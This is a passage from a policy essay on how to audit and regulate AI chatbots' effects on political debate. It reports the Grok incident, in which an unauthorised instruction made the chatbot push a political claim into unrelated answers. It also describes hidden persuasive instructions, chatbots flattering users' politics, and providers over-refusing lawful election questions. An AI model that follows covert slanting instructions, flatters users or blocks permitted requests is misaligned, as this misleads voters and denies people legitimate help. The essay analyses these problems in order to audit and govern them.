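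Slant can also come from how clearly a campaign presents its own material. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots kept citing the website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, because its pages were detailed and clearly labelled. On the economy, they reproduced the Republican message more coherently because Republicans had stated it more consistently. A Democratic-aligned firm commissioned the study, although the finding on the economy was unfavourable to Democrats. If builders in the town publish a clear page on jobs and the council publishes a confusing PDF, the chatbot may favour the builders even if the model is unbiased. The assessor can test for this by giving the chatbot equally clear documents from both sides.

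### Grok in May 2025

Slant sometimes comes from inside the provider. On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began answering questions on X about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk had made similar claims. The company said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation early that morning to make it give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish the instructions, add a review step for changes, and monitor Grok around the clock.

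Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, describes as speculative the US Federal Trade Commission's concern that AI companies secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. But the Grok episode shows that one person inside a company can, within hours, change what a chatbot tells the public, although it involved instructions rather than training, and xAI says it did not approve them.

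People noticed the change to Grok because it was clumsy and Grok's replies were public. A careful instruction in a private chatbot would be harder to find, so an audit needs to include questions that have nothing to do with politics. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instruction made the chatbot bring up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If an assessor held 100 ordinary conversations with such a chatbot, the chance of seeing at least one mention would be 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. The assessor would have to do this every day, since a monthly audit could easily miss a change that lasts for hours. Publishing a chatbot's instructions helps only if outsiders can confirm that the chatbot is using them.

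### Slower damage

The evidence is much weaker on whether chatbots gradually make people's thinking more alike, discourage checking, or reduce trust in true information.

The evidence is strongest on **uniform output**. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. This shows that models give similar answers, but it doesn't show that their users become more alike. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied users directly, having 118 people in India and the US write short texts with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The experiment was small and concerned style. Nobody has shown a comparable narrowing of political opinion across a population, and some uniformity is welcome, because everyone should get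 the same answer to a factual question such as a closing date.

The evidence on reliance is mostly self-reported. In a 2025 survey of 319 office and professional workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, but they may also have chosen easier tasks. anchorchange reports a poll in which 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might, said they would use it to check facts. This is worrying because AI is an unreliable source, but these voters might otherwise not check facts at all.

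A better test is what people know after using a chatbot. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes randomised experiments in Britain in which people researched political issues using either a chatbot or web search. Both groups learned about the same amount. This counts against the idea that chatbots generally misinform people who use them for research, although a short experiment can't show whether years of use weaken people's habit of checking what they're told.

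Surveys so far show little sign of a collapse in trust. In AP-NORC polls, the share of American adults who said it was easy to know whether information is true was 31% in 2019, 36% in 2024 and 37% in 2026. The share who found it difficult was 28% in both 2024 and 2026. But people who feel confident may be failing to notice fakes.

In an experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025), readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* who had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones trusted the news less afterwards, including that newspaper. They also visited its website about 2.5% more often, perhaps because a source they knew had become more valuable. To find out whether people are starting to reject true information, an assessor would have to show the same mix of genuine and fabricated items to comparable groups every year and count how many of the genuine ones they believe.

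## Choosing measures that leave opinions alone

An audit may show that a chatbot gives wrong closing dates, helps Ana more willingly than Ben, or follows a hidden instruction to oppose the tax on second homes. Somebody then has to choose a remedy, and a bad one can do more damage to public debate than the original fault. Four questions help to compare the options:

1. Does the measure apply equally to both sides of an issue?
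2. What evidence shows that it works?
3. What lawful speech does it cost?
4. How could a hostile government or company abuse it?

Who imposes the measure also matters. If one provider decides that its chatbot won't write campaign leaflets, Ben can use a different chatbot, but he probably can't challenge the decision in court. He can challenge the same rule in court if the state imposes it on every provider, but he has no other chatbot to use in the meantime.

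| Measure | Usually imposed by | Equal for both sides? | Evidence that it works | Lawful speech it costs | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | State or company | Yes | Informs people, but barely reduces persuasion | Very little | Officials enforce it only against critics |
| Marking the origin of media | State or company | Yes | Helps while the mark survives | Little, unless it names the author | A government traces dissidents |
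| Checks on bulk automated accounts | Platform or state | Yes | Stops crude campaigns, which few people notice anyway | Some anonymous speech | The checks become a register of names |
| Limits on message speed or length | State or company | Yes | Removed AI's lead over debaters in one experiment | A lot of useful information | Officials apply it only to politics |
| Disclosing an instruction to promote a view | State | Yes, if it covers official views too | Little direct evidence | Little, if operators can stay anonymous | Officials exempt their own messages |
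| Published system prompts | Company | Yes | Weak unless outsiders can confirm them | None directly | Officials demand changes line by line |
| Researcher access to usage data | State | Yes | Good for measuring reach, but slow | Some, if users fear being read | A government reads private conversations |
| User choice of model and settings | Company | Yes | Depends on the default | None | A company hides the setting |
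| Accuracy instructions | Company | Yes, but the side with fewer true facts loses more | Good, in one experiment | Little, unless officials define accuracy | Official figures become the only truth |
| Bans on political campaigning | Company | On paper | Weak, because campaigns have other tools | Material from groups without staff | A company makes exceptions for friends |
| Refusing some topics | Company or state | Often not | Cuts errors by cutting answers | Whole subjects | A government lists topics that embarrass it |
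| Limits near elections | State | On paper | Weak | Answers when voters most want them | Those in office choose the timing |

### Labels inform people but hardly protect them

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Supporters often hope such labels will also make readers more sceptical. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

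The experiment could have missed a small difference. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 530 people. By Lehr's rule, groups of that size give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about 3.5 points, assuming a standard deviation of 20 points and no adjustment for people's first ratings. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a label that halved the effect, but probably not one that reduced it by a tenth.

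Earlier results look less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the labelled source was an AI rather than a health authority. But in a third, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent without changing their view of the advice or their intention to use it.

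Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A label can lower people's opinion of the author, and even their rating of the argument, without much changing how far the argument moves their own view of the policy. Tomaino's experiments suggest that a label might even make people easier to persuade.

The label's weak effect is partly good for free expression. A label that made readers discount everything an AI wrote would have weakened Ana's accurate reasons for the tax as much as it weakened an invented study. People also have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes their minds. But legislators who require a label shouldn't assume that they have dealt with manipulation.

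Marks of origin on images, audio and video help people check whether a recording is genuine. They work badly for text, which anyone can copy without the mark. Someone who makes a fake with freely available software won't add a mark, and viewers who have come to rely on marks may take the fake for a real recording. The mark should record which kind of tool made the file but not who used it, because otherwise a government could trace someone who filmed a police beating.

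### Disclosing the purpose

Ben may care more that a builders' association told the chatbot what to argue than that an AI wrote his answer. A disclosure rule could require a notice such as "The operator has instructed this chatbot to oppose the tax on second homes." The rule would not change the chatbot's argument, and it would apply equally to a chatbot working for the council.

Deciding which instructions count is difficult because almost every operator tells its chatbot to favour something. A hospital's chatbot encourages vaccination, and a church's chatbot defends the church's teaching. If officials decided case by case which of these was "a view" and which was good advice, they would probably exempt their own positions. A narrower rule could cover any instruction to favour one candidate for office or one side of a scheduled vote. It would miss a lot of political persuasion, but officials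 could apply it without judging whether the instruction was sensible.

The rule doesn't need to make operators identify themselves. If a tenants' group fears its landlords, it could disclose the instruction and keep its members' names private. This protects anonymous speech, but Ben couldn't tell whether the operator was a tenants' group or a property developer. A legislature might therefore require names only from operators who spend above a certain amount.

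A company can also avoid the rule by training a view into its model without writing an instruction. Publishing *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, has the same weakness. Outsiders could check a published prompt for an instruction like the one behind Grok's remarks about South Africa, but they would still have to question the chatbot to find out what it had learned in training. Publication also makes it easier for a minister to complain about a particular sentence, so requests for changes should be public too.

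### Data for researchers, settings for users

Researchers need usage data to estimate how many people a chatbot reaches, but it is hard to get. CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief written with EU research funding, calls the process for vetting researchers under the Digital Services Act slow and unreliable, and reports that some platforms have delayed, restricted or blocked access. It proposes a simpler process, binding deadlines, and penalties for companies that don't cooperate.

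The brief also recommends public money for *sock-puppet audits*, in which researchers create accounts that behave like particular kinds of user and record what the service shows them. Researchers using this method on TikTok found that minors were getting highly personalised commercial content that fell outside the legal definition of advertising. Assessors could audit chatbots without using real people's conversations by giving one account the history of a second-home owner and another that of a young tenant, and asking the same question about the tax from both. Researchers who need real usage data should normally get totals rather than transcripts, since people will have fewer political conversations if they think someone may read them.

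Letting users choose is the mildest measure, but providers can also use it as an excuse for not doing more. A provider could let users choose whether their chatbot volunteers political opinions, presents both sides by default, or challenges what they already believe. These settings restrict nobody, but they help only the people who find them. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) makes this point about a proposed EU rule on addictive design, which it compares to the cookie banners that made people tired of privacy law. A good default matters more than a large number of options. The default could be that the chatbot doesn't raise political subjects unless the user does, which treats every opinion the same.

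### Accuracy, refusal and limits near elections

Instructions to be accurate come close to regulating content because somebody has to decide what is accurate. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories far more than its arguments against them. The instruction was the same for both sides, and the difference came from the facts available to each. A rule against lying most restricts the side that relies more on false claims, so an official who saw only the results might mistake this effect for bias.

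A company can adopt such an instruction without much danger to speech, because the model uses its own information and can still argue for either side. A state order is riskier because officials would have to find a particular answer inaccurate to enforce it, and a government with a weak case for its tax would be tempted to treat its own revenue forecast as the truth. A state can get most of the benefit by measuring error rates on settled facts and publishing them for each side.

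A rule that makes AI tools refuse to recommend any candidate looks neutral. According to Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores*, Brazil's electoral court updated its rules for the 2026 elections to forbid AI providers to rank, recommend or suggest candidates, but the main AI tools available in Brazil were still doing so in tests before the vote. The rule passes the reversal test as written, but there is little sign that it worked.

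It can also block useful answers to lawful questions. Suppose Ana asks which of eleven council candidates support the tax, most committed first. A cautious provider would refuse this as a request for a ranking. The refusal does little harm to well-known candidates, but a newcomer whom Ana would have discovered loses a vote. A less restrictive rule would let a chatbot sort candidates by criteria that the user sets, with a source for each position, and forbid the provider to take payment to rank a candidate higher.

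Campaigners sometimes ask for "stronger safeguards" without saying whether they mean better answers or fewer answers. MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026) summarises a study by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe that found ChatGPT and Gemini "unreliable" and "inconsistent" during Hungary's 2026 election. A provider could respond by connecting its chatbot to the official voting notice or by blocking the subject. Blocking is cheaper, so a regulator who wants the chatbot connected to the notice has to ask for that explicitly and count refusals as well as errors.

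The effect of a persuasive conversation is strongest just afterwards, which makes limits near elections appealing, but part of it can last for a month or more. A blackout of a few days therefore mostly gives campaigns a reason to start earlier. *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) describes a 72-hour blackout, along with a ban on deepfakes and compulsory AI labels. If a blackout covers chatbot answers, it also removes them when undecided people are finally looking for information and when correcting false rumours matters most.

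A rule that applies equally to everyone can still raise suspicion if it changes shortly before a vote. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, describes how the court moved to expand its AI rules after an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro was used to campaign despite a communication ban. The court had a serious reason, since an avatar could make such a ban pointless, but everyone knew whose campaign the change would affect first. Unclear rules add to the problem. Archegas (2026), in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?*, reports that a project following the Brazilian courts found novel interpretations of the rules and difficulties in applying them. A legislature could reduce suspicion by barring rule changes for several months before a vote, except those dealing with false information about how to take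 part.

### When a few companies set the rules

Private rules can narrow debate as much as law does, because a few companies provide most of the chatbots people use. These companies also have similar reasons to be cautious, since an offensive leaflet written by a chatbot causes a scandal, while a refusal to write a good one goes unnoticed. If every large provider responds by avoiding the same subjects, users face the equivalent of a legal ban, but with no published law, vote or appeal.

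The usual reply is that users can go elsewhere, and there is good evidence that they currently can. In the Oversight Board's audit, some models refused many requests that others never refused, and people can also run freely available models on their own computers. A state ban would remove the alternatives among lawful providers all at once.

The strength of this reply depends on how many people switch. Suppose 60% of the town uses one chatbot, the chatbot refuses to help with letters against the tax, and one user in ten responds to a refusal by trying another service. The refusal would still apply to 54% of the town. It restricts them less than a law would, and they could write their own letters, but its effect is considerably larger than the phrase "a private company's choice" suggests. If the chatbot instead omits an argument, users who don't notice won't switch.

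Bans on political campaigning show the problem in a milder form. OpenAI's ban applies equally to Ana's side and Ben's, but it favours whoever already has money, because a party with forty staff can do without ChatGPT more easily than six residents with a grievance. It is also unclear where campaigning begins, since a letter to the council is ordinary civic life but becomes a campaign when copies go into two hundred letterboxes. A provider could ban only undisclosed automated campaigning, which is most of what worries people, and still let residents get help with a leaflet.

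States can push companies into such bans without intending to. An EU regulation that took full effect in October 2025 requires labels and records for political advertisements and limits how advertisers target them. Google and Meta decided to stop selling political advertising in the EU. The regulation didn't require this, and the decision affected every party, including those with no other cheap way to reach voters. If chatbots faced a heavy disclosure duty, providers could likewise decide that allowing political conversation isn't worth the effort of complying.

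Brazil came close to ordering social media companies to carry political speech. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 18 November, the electoral court ordered Meta during the presidential runoff not to limit the reach of candidates' content without justification, and also ruled that algorithms may not recommend candidates. Meta attributed the disputed incidents to technical failures and denied political bias. Voters couldn't check that explanation without data from inside the company, which is a better reason to give researchers access than to have a judge decide how widely each post should be shown.

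The US government attacked Brazil's February 2024 restriction on recommendation algorithms. Agência Brasil's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop large technology companies from unbalancing an election in favour of particular candidates. Both governments can claim to be defending free debate, Brazil against platforms and the US against a court.

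An order that chatbots treat all opinions fairly would put an official in charge of measuring fairness. It would also override providers with good reasons to avoid politics, such as one that makes a homework assistant for children. Legislators can limit private power more gently by requiring large providers to tell users when a policy caused a refusal, publish refusal rates for matched requests from both sides, and let people take their history and preferences to a rival. Public bodies can help by not buying the same chatbot for every school, library and job centre.

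### Current European proposals

The European Commission published its proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its central provision, Article 10, would forbid traders to design or run an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply twelve months after the final law enters into force.

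The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) mostly leaves political opinion alone because it covers dealings between businesses and consumers, and its new rules apply only to commercial practices. The rules would clearly apply to a chatbot that invents a shortage to sell someone a roof, but they normally wouldn't apply to a political party's chatbot arguing about a tax, even if it used the same false urgency.

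A blacklist of ten deceptive designs makes the general ban more predictable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list's clear limits on tricks such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, none of which depend on an opinion. It is less clear whether the general ban covers the sentences a chatbot writes or only the buttons and menus around them. Article 10 would let the Commission add to the blacklist without a full new law, so Parliament could usefully specify that no addition may depend on the viewpoint of a message.

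Article 17, on addictive design, could affect political conversation indirectly. It covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions, and treats a decision to keep using a service as potentially commercial. So a chatbot that flattered Ben's politics to keep him talking might come under the law because of the flattery, whichever side he was on. The main remedy is to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models, although 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in.

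The European Democracy Shield, launched in November 2025, is a policy programme, not a single law, and covers work on elections, support for independent media and fact-checkers, and projects to involve citizens. In April 2026, the Commission began preparing one part of it, guidance on using AI in elections. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage*, reports that the Commission wants the guidance to lead to voluntary commitments by political actors. Such commitments suit the four questions well as long as parties of every kind help write them.

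In June 2026 a special committee of the European Parliament called for binding tools, stronger sanctions and a full EU centre for democratic resilience (*Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield*, 2026). Sanctions need a much more exact definition of the offence than voluntary promises do, but "democratic resilience" is no more exact than "civic discourse". The name "European Democracy Shield" alone has already caused suspicion. Euronews' *No, the EU Democracy Shield won't overturn the French election outcome* (2026) rebuts a claim that the programme was a way to rig France's presidential election.

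The most concrete proposal is the European Commission's revision of its election guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines, a group that now includes ChatGPT. The *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* ran from 10 to 23 November 2026. Under the draft, companies should test their recommendation algorithms for manipulation before each national election, keep a record of changes to them for the six months before a vote, and report within 30 days afterwards on how they reduced risks. German voters waited ten months for Google's report, so the 30-day deadline would be a big improvement. Providers could keep the same kind of record for a chatbot's standing instructions.

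The Commission describes the draft as content-neutral, meaning it doesn't ask anyone to delete lawful content or single out a viewpoint. This is looser than the American use of the term. A company has to look at a video to label it a deepfake, and staff who "spot and assess suspicious trends" before they go viral have to decide what makes a trend suspicious. A sudden wave of posts against the tax might come from fake accounts, or from builders who have just read the proposal. The guidelines would be safer if they tied suspicion to account behaviour, such as the creation of hundreds of accounts on the same day. On 2 December, EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for the final version.

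CETEP proposes widening the definition of manipulation in EU law to include "careless influence", which it defines as pursuing a goal without caring whether the other person sees the reasons. This would cover chatbots that nobody designed to deceive, which the AI Act may miss because it focuses on purposeful techniques. But it would also cover most election posters. A poster that says "Homes for locals" promotes a goal without giving reasons, so an official could find the campaign behind it careless whenever that was convenient.

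EU DisinfoLab reports that France's media regulator will require leading creators on YouTube and social media to follow the pluralism rules for television and radio during the 2027 presidential election. Broadcasters can follow such rules through their choice of guests. Applying the rules to chatbots would be harder, because users choose the questions. If most users asked about one candidate, a chatbot could give the others equal time only by bringing them up unasked.

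### One finding and four responses

Suppose a regulator tests a new model and finds it more persuasive than professional campaigners on every policy topic. The model shifts people's opinions by 14 points, compared with 9 for the professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues found something very similar, so a regulator could soon face such a result. This result would not show that the model lies or that anyone has misused it.

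The regulator could **publish the finding**. Voters and rival campaigns would then know how persuasive the model is, and other researchers could repeat the test. Publication doesn't remove any lawful speech, and if the regulator ran the experiment itself, no company has to speak against its will. But publication doesn't reduce the model's influence, and it tells campaign consultants which model to use. The regulator can limit this second problem by withholding the instructions that made the model most persuasive. It should also report accuracy and the effect for each side, because otherwise politicians will interpret the result for themselves.

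A second possibility is to **require disclosure of persuasive instructions**. This addresses the danger that someone will rent the model and use it to persuade voters without telling them. It also gives auditors a rule they can check, because a chatbot that keeps returning to one side of the tax debate without a notice is probably breaking it. The requirement would restrict speech only slightly, but it may not protect people much, since people in several experiments changed their minds even when they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them. Foreign operators would ignore the requirement, and a provider that had trained a slant into its model would have no instruction to disclose.

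A **cap on throughput** would have a more direct effect. When researchers shortened and slowed an AI's messages, its lead over coached debaters disappeared, which suggests that a cap could reduce the AI's persuasive effect from 14 points to about 10. The cap also treats both sides of an issue alike. However, it works largely by withholding information. A cap on every conversation would make chatbots less useful to students, patients and programmers just to make them less persuasive on political issues such as housing. Limiting the cap to political conversations would require software to decide what is political, and American courts would probably treat it as a content-based restriction on speech.

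A better cap would limit messages that people haven't asked for. A limit of a hundred such automated messages an hour from each account would leave Ben's long answer alone but make it harder to send a similar answer to everyone in town. It may also do more good than making each conversation less persuasive. Reducing the share of people reached from 8% to 2% cuts the average effect across the population by three-quarters, while reducing the effect of each conversation from 14 points to 10 cuts it by less than a third. Operators will try to get round the limit by opening more accounts, so platforms also need checks on bulk registration, preferably ones that confirm a real person is registering without recording their identity.

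Finally, the regulator could ask for a **ban on political persuasion** by AI. Providers that complied would remove most of the risk from their own services, and the rule wouldn't single out any political side. But the ban would do a lot of harm. Ana and Ben would both lose help with their letters, as would people who can't write well or can't afford a consultant. The ban would also cover corrections, because talking someone out of a false belief about vaccines or a stolen election is persuasion, and often political. The models in the conspiracy experiments did this well. Professionals could still persuade people for money, and dishonest operators could run a freely available model on their own computers.

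Existing law already covers some of the harms a ban would target. Şimşek gives criminal law a limited role, aimed at harmful uses such as fraud, impersonation, coercion and electoral interference. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses a model to impersonate a council official without taking action against anyone who uses the same model to argue honestly.

The regulator in this example should publish the finding straight away and ask the legislature for a narrow disclosure duty covering votes and candidates. It should prepare the cap on unsolicited messages but hold it back until usage data shows a need, for instance if the share of voters receiving automated political messages passes a preset level. It should not ask for the ban. If the model later turns out to win arguments by inventing evidence, the regulator can correct that specific fault in arguments on both sides of the tax.
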